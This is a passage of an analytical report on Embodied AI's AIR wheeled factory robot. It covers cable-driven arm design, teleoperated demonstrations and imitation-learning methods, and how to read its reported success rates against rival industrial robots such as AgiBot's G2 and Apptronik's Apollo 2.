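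The elbow motor can cancel this by letting out or winding in 21 mm of cable as the shoulder moves, but then the two motors have to work in step, and any error at the shoulder also affects the elbow. Engineers can instead route each cable so that its path stays the same length. *D3-ARM* (2025) describes a cable-driven arm as "fully decoupled", meaning that each joint can move without disturbing the others. It cites several earlier attempts, including a 2008 manipulator with "motion-decoupled joints" and a 2020 mechanism that keeps a tendon's length constant through a rotating joint. These attempts suggest that engineers understand the problem well but have no standard solution. Embodied AI has not disclosed which approach AIR uses, if either.

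Finally, cables wear out. A robot that handles a part every 30 seconds for 16 hours a day, 250 days a year, makes 480,000 movements a year, and each one bends the cables over their pulleys and straightens them again. Tight bends wear a cable faster, so small pulleys keep an arm slim but shorten the cables' life. Cables also lengthen slightly as they settle, and someone then has to tighten them and recalibrate the joints. A factory needs to know how many hours a cable lasts and how long it takes to change one. A cable that a technician can replace in ten minutes may cost less over time than a gearbox inside an elbow. No durability figures for AIR have appeared so far, and because the robot was built within the year, there has probably not been time to collect convincing ones.

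### The difficulty of simulating a tendon drive

Simulators save robot builders time because a virtual arm can fail thousands of times without breaking. They normally treat a robot as rigid parts with a motor at each joint, which is nearly true of conventional arms. A tendon drive adds cables that stretch, friction that depends on which way the cable last moved, and joints whose movements disturb each other. If the simulation leaves these out, movements that work in simulation may miss their targets on the real robot.

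In a January thesis advertisement, Embodied AI noted that simulators do not yet support such new hardware as standard, and offered a student the job of building a model in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator. Humanoid used the same simulator, and credits its five-month development largely to prototypes that closely matched their simulations. Embodied AI seems not to have had a model good enough to work that way in January, so it probably relied more on building and testing parts. That would make its nine-month development somewhat more impressive, and would help explain why it trains its robots on recordings of people operating them, which need no simulation.

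### Specifications missing from the launch coverage

ICTjournal does not give AIR's price, height, total weight, number of joints, reach, speed or battery life, or say how precisely its arms repeat a movement. It also does not describe the robot's hands or mention the head that Embodied AI planned in January. No paper by Stella, Hughes or Kai Junge, the company's hardware lead, appears to describe AIR's arm, so there are no laboratory measurements either.

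Other makers have published more about their robots at a similar stage. For Humanoid's wheeled prototype, eWeek's *This Industrial Humanoid Robot Just Hit a Major Milestone This Month* gives a height of 220 cm, a top speed of 7.2 km/h and 29 powered joint movements, not counting the hands. The robot can reach objects from floor level to two metres high, and it can reach 60 cm into a shelf. It can lift up to 15 kg with both arms, and more when the load is close to its body.

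Reach is probably the most useful missing number for AIR, because the payload means little without it. Holding 5 kg at 0.6 m takes about twice the torque of holding it at 0.3 m, and "up to 5 kg" could refer to either. Details of the hands would be almost as useful, since a gripper with two flat fingers can hold a connector but cannot easily turn it over. Battery life may matter less than it seems, because a robot that spends its shift at one bench could stay plugged in.

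## How the robot is taught a factory task

AIR learns a factory task, such as taking a cable from a bin and plugging it into a socket, from demonstrations in which a person controls the robot remotely. Embodied AI estimates that the robot can usually go from these demonstrations to working alone within a month, according to Netzwoche. The company has not published how many demonstrations a task needs or which kind of policy AIR uses.

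### Recording the demonstrations

In January 2026, Embodied AI advertised a student project on teleoperating the humanoid, starting from a leader-follower design. The operator moves a pair of small "leader" arms by hand, and the robot's arms copy the angle of each joint. The student could also experiment with joysticks, motion capture and feedback that lets the operator feel what the robot touches.

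*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-armed system of this kind that cost less than $20,000. It did better than a handheld virtual-reality controller for precise work, and the weight of the leader arms helped by slowing the operator and damping small tremors. The system recorded images from four cameras and all the joint positions 50 times a second. A 12-second run therefore gives 600 training examples, each pairing what the robot observed with the action the operator commanded next.

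Zhao and colleagues recorded the leader arm's position as the action, rather than the position of the robot's own arm. The gap between the two determines how hard the robot pushes. When an operator presses a plug into a socket, the robot's hand stops at the resistance while the leader arm keeps moving, and the motors push harder as the gap widens. A policy trained only on where the hand went might bring the plug to the socket but never push it in. Recording the leader arm's position probably matters even more for a yielding arm like AIR's. In the cable-driven arm imagined earlier, a push of 18 N required a gap of 20 mm.

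### What training does, and why small errors compound

The training method is imitation learning, in which the policy learns to do what the operator did. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the objective as

π̂ = argmin over π of E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d(π*)

Here s is a situation the robot can be in, π is a policy and π* is the operator. The loss ℓ(s, π) measures how much the policy's action in s differs from the operator's, and d(π*) is the distribution of situations that arise while the operator is in control. In practice, the computer adjusts the policy until the average loss over all recorded moments is as small as possible.

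The weakness of training the policy on an operator's recordings is that they cover only situations the operator got into. Once the robot works alone, its own actions determine what it sees next. If its hand drifts 5 mm to the left, the camera may show a view missing from the recordings, because a skilled operator never drifted there. The policy's next action is then less reliable, and the hand may drift further.

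Ross and colleagues give a bound on how bad this can get. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε per step in situations like the recorded ones, the task has T steps, and each step that goes badly costs at most 1. If J is the expected total cost of a run, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

The chance of making an error at some point is at most εT, and one error can spoil up to T steps, which gives the square. Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, which also trains the policy on situations that its own errors lead to. Up to a constant, the bound then becomes

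J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uεT

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the operator takes over straight afterwards.

If ε = 0.001 and T = 500, or about 17 seconds of movement at 30 steps a second, the extra loss from plain imitation can reach 0.001 × 500² = 250, half the number of steps. With DAgger and u = 1, it is 0.001 × 500 = 0.5, again up to a constant.

The figure of 250 bad steps is an upper bound, and most robots should do better. About 39 percent of runs would contain an error, and if the robot never recovered from its first one, the average run would have about 107 bad steps. The 0.5 is optimistic because it assumes that ε stays the same, although a policy that has to handle more situations may make more errors. It also assumes that the operator could quickly undo any mistake. An operator can do that when a hand is 5 mm off course, but not when a pin is bent,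 and u can then be nearly as large as T. The proof also requires a number of correction rounds that grows roughly with uT, which would mean hundreds of rounds here, while a factory might manage twenty in a month.

### The methods in the job advertisements

One Embodied AI job advertisement, for a software engineer, lists ACT, diffusion policies, vision-language-action models, DAgger and reinforcement learning. Another, *Junior-mid lvl robotics and AI engineer*, mentions prototyping controllers based on "ACT, Pi0.5, etc". The company wanted its engineers to work with these methods, but AIR itself may run one of them, a mixture, or something else.

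Zhao and colleagues developed ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) for their two-armed system. The policy predicts a chunk of k future actions at once. With k = 100, a 500-step run requires five decisions instead of 500, so the robot has fewer opportunities to drift.

A chunk of 100 actions can also go wrong in more ways than a single action. If the chance of an error grew in proportion to the length of the chunk, the worst-case bound would not improve. Chunking helps when the actions form one movement, such as reaching for a connector, that is easier to predict as a whole than step by step.

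The disadvantage is that the robot moves without using new camera images until the chunk ends. At 30 steps a second, 100 actions take 3.3 seconds, long enough for a cable to slip. Zhao and colleagues therefore had the policy predict a new chunk at every step and averaged the overlapping predictions for the current moment. From 50 demonstrations, about ten minutes of recording, their robot learned tasks such as slotting in a battery with 80 to 90 percent success. Its arms were accurate only to 5–8 mm, so the policy must have corrected much of the error using the cameras, which is encouraging for AIR because its cables stretch.

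Diffusion policies work well when operators do the same job in different ways. If a connector lies face down, an operator may roll it left in one run and right in the next. A policy trained to minimise the average difference between its actions and the operators' may aim between the two and press straight down. A diffusion policy starts with a random sequence of actions and removes the randomness in several rounds until a plausible movement remains, so it can roll the connector left or right. This takes more computation than predicting the movement in one step.

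π0.5, from the US company Physical Intelligence, is a vision-language-action model. It combines a model trained on images and text with a smaller "action expert" that generates movements, and it takes instructions in words. Unlike ACT, which usually learns a task from scratch, π0.5 has already trained on data from many robots and from the web. The user then fine-tunes it, meaning that they continue its training on demonstrations of their own task.

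Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, tested how much this earlier training helps. In simulation, π0.5 needed between a half and a fifth as many demonstrations as its predecessor π0, which has the same architecture. On ten long tasks, π0.5 reached 63.5 percent success with 25 demonstrations in total. With all 379 demonstrations, about 15 times as many, it reached 98 percent.

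### Corrections and reinforcement learning

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, begins with a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations. That policy then controls the robot, and an expert supplies the right action for each situation the robot gets into. The developers add these examples to the old data, retrain the policy on everything and repeat the process. The data now includes errors, such as the hand drifting 5 mm to the left, and the movements that correct them.

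This is awkward with teleoperation, as Zhao and colleagues point out, because the operator would have to demonstrate the right movement while the robot was making a different one. In a more practical version, the robot works until something goes wrong, then the operator takes over and the system records the correction. Embodied AI's remote corrections, as Brejlová describes them, resemble this. But the operator may step in only when the cable is already tangled, in which case the data contain no corrections for the small errors that led to the tangle.

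The leader arms must match the robot's pose before the operator takes control, or the robot will jerk. Another of the January student projects was to try out ways of switching between autonomous and teleoperated motion.

In reinforcement learning, the robot tries variations of a movement and receives a reward when it succeeds. It can find a faster way to insert a plug than the operator showed it. But the method needs many attempts and an automatic way to detect success, and failed attempts on a real line may damage parts. Simulation avoids this, but a cable-driven robot is hard to simulate well. Embodied AI would therefore probably use reinforcement learning to improve a policy that mostly works, rather than to teach a task from scratch.

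The junior engineer's job also includes computer vision and state machines. A state machine is a conventional program that steps through fixed stages, such as "find the connector", "grasp it" and "insert it". Possibly, a learned policy handles only the stages that are hard to program. This would fit Brejlová's report that the company combines several small models, each for a specific task.

### What "developed in-house" can mean

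ICTjournal describes AIR's AI software as developed in-house. However, the job advertisement for a software engineer is for "library and framework integrators rather than from-scratch builders". One of the libraries it lists is LeRobot, an open-source package from the AI company Hugging Face that includes ready-made versions of ACT, diffusion policies and π0.5.

Both descriptions can be true. Embodied AI may have written the operator's interface, the control software for the robot's unusual arms and the system that sends recordings from the factory to the training computers, and taken the learning algorithms from elsewhere. That would be sensible for a small company, but competitors could use the same algorithms, so Embodied AI's advantage would have to come from its hardware, recordings and factory experience.

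### How many demonstrations one task takes

Public tests of LeRobot's policies are probably the best available guide to how long AIR's training should take. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) used the library to train four policies on the same task, picking up a green ball and putting it in a basket while ignoring two red balls. Cowling trained each policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations and tested it on a cheap robot arm with the balls in ten fixed arrangements. A run succeeded if the green ball was in the basket within 30 seconds.

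The table shows the success rates for the three policies that match methods in Embodied AI's advertisements.

| Policy | 12 demos | 25 demos | 50 demos | 100 demos | 200 demos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, trained from scratch | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| π0.5, action expert fine-tuned | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| Diffusion policy, idle starts removed | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

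Most of these rates come from 40 runs, so each could be off by about 15 percentage points. Diffusion policy had fewer runs in most columns. π0.5 clearly did better with little data, but ACT's lead with 100 or more demonstrations could be chance.

π0.5 may also be capable of more than 75 percent. Cowling kept its vision-language part fixed during fine-tuning. When Chand and Villa Floran did the same in simulation, its success rate fell from 98 to 47 percent on long tasks and from about 98 to 74 percent on a set of short ones. Cowling also used the same number of training steps for every amount of data, so the larger datasets may have needed longer training.

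Some of the worst failures came mostly from how the data was prepared and how the model was trained, rather than from the amount of data. Cowling's demonstrations began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved. With diffusion policy, the arm never started moving in 106 of 110 runs, apparently because the policy had learned the pause. After he cut the pauses from the recordings, the arm failed to start in 15 of 150 runs. π0.5 succeeded in only 4 of 110 runs when fine-tuned with a common memory-saving method that trains a small set of added parameters. It succeeded in 130 of 200 when the whole action expert was trained. Finding the cause of a problem like this can take a company days.

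A recorded demonstration lasted 17 seconds on average, so 200 of them took about 57 minutes. With 20 seconds to reset the balls between runs, an operator could record them all in about two hours. Training π0.5 on one graphics processor took about 10.5 hours (6,000 steps at 6.3 seconds each), so it could run overnight.

Plugging in a cable is harder than dropping a felt ball into a basket, but even 2,000 demonstrations at the same pace would take only about 21 hours. The earlier figure of 160 operator hours, a full month of teleoperation, therefore looks much too high for a single short task. If 21 hours is closer, AIR needs less human time than the 60 to more than 200 hours Mala gives for reprogramming a conventional robot, not counting engineers' time for training and testing.

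### Changes in light and camera position

A policy has to keep working when the light changes after recording, for example when afternoon sun reaches the bench. Dimming alone seems to be a minor problem. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), the same four kinds of policy that Cowling tested showed no detectable loss when the room became 11.5 times darker, though the experiment could not rule out a loss of 10 percentage points. The camera had adjusted automatically, so the brightness of its images changed by only 3 percent.

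*Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports a similar test of another policy. The policy succeeded in 49 of 50 runs at about 300 lux and 46 of 50 at 27 lux. The three additional failures were all in one task, sweeping a cylinder.

But in *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a test on real robots, switching off the lamps inside the robot's enclosure cut ACT's success rate at folding a towel from 60 to 7 percent. π0.5 was less affected, but its success rate fell on all three tasks. Only the room's overhead lighting remained, so the change may have moved the shadows as well as dimming the scene, and adjusting a camera's exposure cannot correct for shadows.

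Moving the camera lowers success more consistently. In the dynamics-aware study, turning the camera's view by about 13° reduced success to 11 of 50 runs. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, found that policies were especially sensitive to the position of the wrist camera.

Because AIR is on wheels, it may not park in exactly the same place each time, but this should be manageable if its cameras are all on the robot. Parking 2 cm to the left then moves the cameras and the arms together, so the images change as if the bin and the socket had moved. Demonstrations with the bin and socket in varied positions can cover this. A knock that tilts a camera is worse because it changes the view without moving the arms, so it is worth checking the camera mounts before retraining the policy.

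### Whether a month is enough

A month has about 20 working days, enough for perhaps 20 rounds of recording by day, training overnight and testing the next morning. Cowling's ACT policy reached 93 percent with 100 demonstrations and one fixed recipe, so Embodied AI's claim is plausible for a short task at one bench.

Getting from there to a useful level of reliability probably takes most of the month. With a part every 30 seconds, a robot that succeeds 93 percent of the time fails about 70 times in an eight-hour shift. Improvements also become harder to measure. When Cowling tested the same policy twice in blocks of ten runs, the results differed by two successes on average. Engineers would need more than 400 runs of each version to reliably distinguish a 95 percent success rate from a 90 percent one. At 30 seconds a run, that takes over three hours per version.

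The claim also depends on what Embodied AI means by "autonomous". In its January advertisement, the company describes "human-supervised semi-autonomy" as an intermediate step, in which the robot carries out short segments of a task and a person coordinates them. It also acknowledges that learned controllers struggle with long tasks, recovering from errors and large changes to a task. A month is easy to believe if "autonomous" includes frequent help from a remote operator, but working a full shift without help is a much stronger claim. The launch coverage gives no figures for how often people had to step in.

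### Passing a skill to another robot

Embodied AI claims that robots can pass on learned skills. This is easy to believe for two identical robots, since it mostly means copying a file. But two AIRs may differ slightly because cables stretch and settle, so the second robot will need careful calibration, and its cameras must be in the same places as the first robot's.

A policy trained on one robot may not work on a robot with a different body. A policy that outputs seven joint angles cannot directly control an arm with six joints. Even with the same joints, a forearm 1 cm longer puts the hand about 1 cm from where it would be on the original arm, which is 20 times the half-millimetre tolerance of the example socket. Cameras can help correct this, but the policy has learned how the original arm looks and moves. *KITE* (2026) proposes using one program to learn how to handle the object and another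 to work out how a particular arm can do it.

On 16 April 2026, EPFL presented another approach, Kinematic Intelligence, from Aude Billard's Learning Algorithms and Systems Laboratory. The researchers used motion capture to record people placing, pushing and throwing objects, and converted the recordings into general movement strategies. They also classified the physical limits of different robot designs, such as how far each joint can turn and which positions the robot must avoid. The software uses this classification to fit a strategy to a particular robot.

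In the assembly-line test that EPFL describes, a person pushed a wooden block off a conveyor belt onto a workbench, placed it on a table and threw it into a basket. Three different commercial robots then each performed part of the sequence, and the system still worked when the researchers changed which robot did which step. This is good evidence that a movement can transfer between bodies, but weaker evidence about handling a soft cable, where the difficult part is responding to camera images.

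This work has no documented link to AIR. ICTjournal's journalist made the comparison, and EPFL's announcement does not mention Embodied AI. The company came out of a different laboratory, Josie Hughes's CREATE lab.

The company's two-arm cell would be a better test. AIR may not yet be able to do the cell's tasks, even though the two share software. If their arms differ, a policy from the cell would probably need new demonstrations on AIR, though perhaps far fewer than the task originally took.

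## Customer trials and contracts before the launch

Embodied AI already had robots working for customers when it launched AIR, and all the published success rates come from those older machines. The table separates the evidence by robot and customer.

| Evidence | Robot | Customer | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use on a production line | Two-arm cell | One, unnamed | None |
| Cable-handling test | Two-arm cell | A consumer electronics maker | 98% reliability, against a target of 90% |
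| Paid pilots | Robots deployed before the launch | Large manufacturers, including a consumer electronics company and a global automotive and industrial supplier | 95% average success rate |
| Trials of AIR | AIR | Several manufacturers, unnamed | None |

### The two-arm cell and the paid pilots

Some of these rows may describe the same customer. The company in the cable-handling test that Netzwoche reports is probably the consumer electronics company that ICTjournal lists among the paying pilot customers, and the test may have been its pilot. The factory with the cell on its line could belong to that company too. Embodied AI may therefore have had as few as two industrial customers.

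If the 95 percent average includes the 98 percent result, the robots did worse elsewhere. Assuming each pilot counts equally, the other pilot would have reached 92 percent if there were two, and the other two would have averaged 93.5 percent if there were three. But an average over a whole pilot may include early weeks when the robots were still learning, so they may have been well above 95 percent by the end.

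The cell on the production line is probably the best commercial evidence the company has, even without a success rate. A machine on a line affects the factory's output, so the customer has good reason to remove it if it fails too often. A purchase after a trial, or an order for another cell, would be stronger evidence. The launch coverage does not mention a purchase, or how many hours a day the cell runs.

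"Deployed" robots may also have been at customer sites for only a few days. In its advertisement for a junior engineer, Embodied AI puts the word "deployment" in inverted commas and expects staff to bring robots to customer sites "when needed", which could describe either a short visit or a permanent installation.

### What the success rates mean in a shift

A robot that makes one attempt a minute makes 480 attempts in an eight-hour shift. At a success rate of 90 percent it fails 48 times, at 95 percent 24 times, and at 98 percent about 10 times. Going from 95 to 98 percent therefore removes more than half of the failures.

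The cost of these failures depends on whether the robot simply tries again, a worker has to clear the fault, or the failure ruins a part. The table uses assumed values of three minutes to clear a fault and €40 for a ruined circuit board.

| Success rate | Failures in 480 attempts | Parts that fail twice in a row | Time to clear all failures | Cost if each failure ruins a board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
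| 90% | 48 | 4.8 | 144 minutes | €1,920 |
| 95% | 24 | 1.2 | 72 minutes | €960 |
| 98% | 9.6 | 0.2 | 29 minutes | €384 |

Even a 90 percent success rate may be good enough if the robot can try again. When it drops a cable, it picks it up and loses a minute. If second attempts succeed as often as first ones, only about five parts a shift need a person. That is optimistic, because a cable that was too tangled to grip the first time is probably still tangled. If half of the second attempts fail, a robot with a 95 percent success rate leaves 12 parts a shift for a worker.

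A failure that stops the line wastes much more working time, because everyone on the line has to wait. Suppose 20 people work there. At 95 percent, they lose 24 hours of work in total to 72 minutes of stoppages, while the robot saves the eight hours of the one worker it replaced. At 98 percent, they still lose 9.6 hours. Factories can avoid most of this with a buffer, a small stock of parts that keeps the next station busy while someone frees the robot.

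The robot can need an even higher success rate if its failures damage parts. If a worker's shift costs the factory €250, six ruined boards cancel out almost all the savings in wages. The robot would need a success rate of nearly 99 percent to break even, before counting its own price. If each failure ruined only a €2 cable, the loss at a 95 percent success rate would be €48 a shift, which many factories could accept.

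The electronics maker's target of 90 percent is low for a production line, perhaps because failures at that station had minor consequences or because the target was only a condition for continuing the trial. Beating the target was a good result, but it does not show that the cell could work a shift unattended.

### What counts as a success

Embodied AI does not seem to have explained publicly how it measures either figure, and the two may measure different things. ICTjournal gives a success rate, while Netzwoche uses the word *Zuverlässigkeit*, or reliability, which in a factory can also mean the share of time a machine is working. A cell that was available 98 percent of the time would be out of action for about 10 minutes a shift, and could still drop many cables while running. The customer's target makes a success rate the more likely meaning.

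"Cable handling" is also vague, since taking a cable out of a bin and laying it on a tray is much easier than plugging it into a socket. If a job has four steps and the robot completes each one 98 percent of the time, it completes the whole job only about 92 percent of the time (0.98⁴), which would mean about 37 failures a shift instead of 10.

Help from people matters even more. Suppose a robot completes 85 percent of its attempts alone and a remote operator rescues another 10 percent. The company could reasonably report a 95 percent success rate, since the factory gets its parts. But the operator would have to step in 48 times a shift, or once every ten minutes. If each rescue took two minutes, one operator could handle at most five such robots, and fewer in practice because some would need help at the same time.

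Some companies do publish their definition of a successful trial. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the US robot maker Figure counted a household trial as successful only if the robot completed the whole task. Its robots did so in 56 percent of trials across 30 unfamiliar homes. The tasks were too different for this success rate to show much about whose robots are better, but the definition makes clear what the rate measures.

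A 98 percent rate would not by itself set Embodied AI apart from conventional automation. The automation company ABB advertises a 98 percent yield for its cobots and small robots in assembling flexible printed circuit cables, with a target of 28 seconds per cycle. At that speed and yield, a robot would complete about 1,030 cycles in eight hours and fail in about 21 of them. Embodied AI has published no cycle time for its cell, so its 98 percent could come from a much slower robot.

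ABB's figure is also a marketing claim, and its system relies on operators to change the gripper or an alignment fixture whenever they switch to another type of cable, which a learning robot might not need. To have an advantage, Embodied AI's cell would have to cope with loose cables or switch between products with less work, and a success rate on one task cannot show that it does either.

### How many attempts lie behind the figures

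The number of attempts behind each percentage is also missing. If the cell succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 93 to 99 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). In a shift of 480 attempts, that would mean anywhere from about 5 to 34 failures. With 980 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range narrows to about 97 to 99 percent.

Even 100 attempts would be enough to show that the cell had beaten its target. A robot with a true success rate of 90 percent would succeed 98 times or more in only about one in 500 such tests. Telling 98 percent from 95 is much harder. A robot with a true rate of 95 percent would, by luck, reach at least 98 out of 100 in about one test in eight. If a company ran five such tests and announced the best one, it would have an almost even chance of reporting 98 percent or more. Embodied AI has also published the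 lower average, which makes this less of a concern.

The test conditions may matter more than the small sample. At one attempt a minute, 100 attempts take less than two hours, so a pilot lasting several weeks would produce thousands. But even ten thousand attempts at one bench, with cables from one supplier and under the same lamps, would be a poor guide to the success rate at another bench, however precisely they measured it at the first.

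### The trials of AIR

Sources report only that trials of AIR itself were under way. In *Embodied AI Unveils AIR, a Physically Safe Humanoid Robot*, the company describes the robot as "already being tested with global manufacturers", which could include tests in the company's own laboratory on a customer's parts. ICTjournal places the trials *chez plusieurs fabricants*, at several manufacturers' sites. Nobody has confirmed that the hosts are existing pilot customers, though they would be the obvious ones.

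Embodied AI built the robot in nine months, so the trials cannot have lasted long. If AIR takes up to a month to learn a new task, the company might still have been recording demonstrations for a trial that began in October when it launched the robot. The lack of results in early November is therefore not a bad sign.

The cell's results are some reason for optimism, because AIR runs the same AI software. But the cell is fixed in place, so its cameras, arms and bins can stay in the same positions for months. AIR has to park itself at a bench and work with arms that yield, so its success rate on the same cables would probably be lower at first.

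### Contracts and orders

The only industrial contracts ICTjournal reports are the paid pilots. A consumer electronics maker is usually an OEM, so Embodied AI could truthfully claim contracts with OEMs based on the pilots alone. Readers might take that claim to mean that a large manufacturer had committed to buying AIR in quantity, but there is no evidence of that.

Embodied AI had not yet opened orders for AIR when it launched the robot. ICTjournal wrote on 10 November, four days after the launch, that the company now planned to open them. A manufacturer may have reserved some robots privately, but Embodied AI has not announced any reservations, price or delivery date. The company could take orders well before the CE marking planned for 2027 and deliver the robots after it.

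The only buyer that Embodied AI has named appears to be MIT, which startup.ch lists as the customer for an early soft arm in 2024. No named factory customer, order for AIR or trial result seems to have become public between Netzwoche's article of 11 November and early December. Manufacturers often ask suppliers to keep trials confidential, so the missing names are not suspicious, but without them outsiders cannot ask the customers how the robots performed. The company has not said how many cells or AIR robots it has built.

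## Other factory robots on the market when AIR appeared

By November 2026, several of AIR's rivals had at least one named customer, and one of them, the G2 from the Shanghai company AgiBot, had worked on a production line for months. The G2 is also the rival most like AIR. The Robot Report's *AGIBOT produces 15,000th robot, marking a milestone in embodied AI deployment* (2026) describes it as a wheeled robot with a humanoid torso and arms.

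### Robots already at work in factories

Longcheer Technology, which makes tablets and phones for other brands, uses the G2 at a plant in Nanchang, China. The robots take tablets off the line, place them in test fixtures, then sort the good ones from the faulty ones. In an April press release, AgiBot (2026) claimed a success rate of over 99.9 percent and an output of about 3,000 tablets a shift. That would mean no more than about three failures a shift.

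The release also gives a cycle time of 19 to 20 seconds and a throughput of up to 310 tablets an hour. At one tablet per cycle, a robot would handle only 180 to 190 an hour, so the higher figure is probably based on either two tablets per cycle or more than one robot.

*China's embodied intelligence is moving from stage to factory floor* (Chi, 2026) reports that by September, eight G2s had reached 80 to 90 percent of human efficiency and logged more than 3,000 continuous hours. The figures come from media reports that cited project managers. The 3,000 hours would amount to 125 days per robot if each one ran that long, or about 16 days per robot if that is the combined total.

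"Efficiency" here probably means speed, and a robot slower than a person can still do more in a day. AgiBot puts downtime at under 4 percent. A robot running around the clock with 4 percent downtime, at 85 percent of a person's speed, would do about 20 hours of human work a day.

AgiBot's figures for set-up time differ widely. The release advertises integration into the line within 36 hours, but Longcheer's robotics manager says in it that the project takes four months. Both can be true if the 36 hours cover only installing robots that engineers had already prepared. In Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), an AgiBot executive gives about four months for the first workstation and one to two weeks for each later copy.

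AIR's figure of one month for a new task covers only the time from the first demonstrations to autonomous work. AgiBot's four months probably also include planning, engineering and tests on the line, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.

In April, AgiBot planned to have 100 robots in use by the third quarter. Ten days before that quarter ended, Chi still counted eight at Nanchang, though AgiBot may have sent others elsewhere. The company had built 15,000 robots by the end of June, but not all of them were G2s in factories, since it also makes four-legged robots and cleaning machines. Another Chinese maker, Galaxy General, claims to have more than a thousand robots in the factories of companies such as Bosch, Toyota and SAIC.

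Google DeepMind's work with Mercedes-Benz is at an earlier stage. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's new vision-language-action model on 10 November, four days after AIR's launch. Mercedes-Benz had already used the model to control Apollo 2, a humanoid from the US company Apptronik, on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, while a second Google model kept track of the overall job. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept.

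Google did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many parts the robots sorted, how fast they worked or how often people had to help, according to Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele* (2026). Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that after a few weeks of additional training, the robots' performance fell only slightly when they moved to the real lines, 宋 reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026). Cardenas and Mercedes-Benz both have a financial interest in the robots' success. Mercedes-Benz had invested in Apptronik by March 2025, according to Autocar's *Mercedes-Benz begins using AI robotics to make its cars* (2025).

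### Robots with orders, pilots or plans

Among the European rivals, the London company Humanoid claims the most demand, with 34,000 pre-orders. In July it raised $152 million at a valuation above $1 billion, and a Bosch subsidiary agreed to manufacture its wheeled robots, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A*. The market research firm Omdia credits AgiBot with 5,168 humanoids shipped in 2025 and a 39 percent share, which puts the world market at about 13,000 that year. Humanoid's claimed pre-orders are more than two and a half times that total. A pre-order can commit a buyer to very little, so deliveries will be a better guide to demand.

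Humanoid has well-known partners. Siemens (2026) announced in April that it was working with Humanoid to deploy the HMND 01 robot in industrial operations. The German parts maker Schaeffler supplies Humanoid with actuators, the units that move a robot's joints, and plans to use Humanoid's AI models across its own factories (Xu, 2026, *‘Space race of our time’*). Schaeffler also joined the July funding round. Because it is a supplier and an investor, its interest in the robot is weaker evidence than an order from a company with no other stake.

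UMA, a Paris company, is closer to Embodied AI in its stage of development. It is planning Northstar, a lightweight humanoid for factories, warehouses and eventually homes. The company was in talks with about 50 potential customers and planned pilots for 2026, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Tesla Optimus scientist launches UMA to build Europe’s humanoid robot*. It also plans a mobile industrial robot with two arms for warehouses and assembly lines, which would compete with AIR more directly than Northstar would. UMA's chief executive, Rémi Cadene, previously led LeRobot, the open-source package that Embodied AI expects its engineers to use.

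Mimic, from Zurich, puts robotic hands with 21 joints on standard industrial arms rather than building a whole robot. It trains the hands on recordings of workers doing their normal jobs. SiliconANGLE's *Mimic raises $16M to build AI models for human-like robotic hands* (2025) reports pilots with manufacturers, including global car brands, but the company did not name them.

| Robot | Body | Factory task | Where it works | Headline figure | Who reports it |
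|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | Torso and two arms on wheels | Repetitive manual work | Trials at unnamed manufacturers | No results for AIR itself | Embodied AI |
| AgiBot G2 | Torso and two arms on wheels | Loading tablets into test fixtures | Eight robots at Longcheer | Over 99.9% success; 80–90% of human efficiency | AgiBot; project managers |
| Apollo 2 with Google's models | Two legs, five-fingered hands | Sorting metal brackets | Trials at two Mercedes-Benz plants | 96% success | Google DeepMind |
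| Humanoid's HMND 01 | Versions on wheels and on legs | Industrial operations | Siemens | 34,000 pre-orders | Humanoid |
| UMA's Northstar | Lightweight humanoid | Manufacturing and logistics | Pilots planned for 2026 | About 50 potential customers | UMA |
| Mimic's hands | Hands on standard arms | Assembly, packaging and sorting | Pilots at unnamed manufacturers | About 7 kg per hand | Mimic |

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

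The G2 has the highest success rate at 99.9 percent, followed by Apollo 2 at 96 and Embodied AI's older robots at 95. This ranking is of very little use for judging which robot is best, mainly because the tasks differ so much. Tablets are rigid and identical, and the test fixture stays in one place, so the G2's job is fairly close to what conventional robots already do well. Brackets lying loose in a bin are harder to handle, and cables are harder still because they don't keep their shape.

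Success rates can depend heavily on the task. In Google DeepMind's July results for an earlier model, Apollo with one type of hand succeeded in 92 percent of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36 percent at screwing one in, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The gap between these two very similar tasks is 56 percentage points, while the three factory figures are within five points of each other.

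The result also depends on what counts as one attempt. If Apollo 2's 96 percent is for single brackets and a container holds ten, the robot fills only about 66 percent of containers without an error (0.96¹⁰) and would need help with about one in three. If the 96 percent is for full containers, the robot gets about 99.6 percent of brackets right and would need help with one container in 25.

Speed can matter more than success rate. A robot that attempts a part every 20 seconds and succeeds 96 percent of the time completes about 173 parts an hour, while one that takes a minute and succeeds 99.9 percent of the time completes about 60. Most factories would prefer the faster robot unless failures are expensive. Google has not published speed figures.

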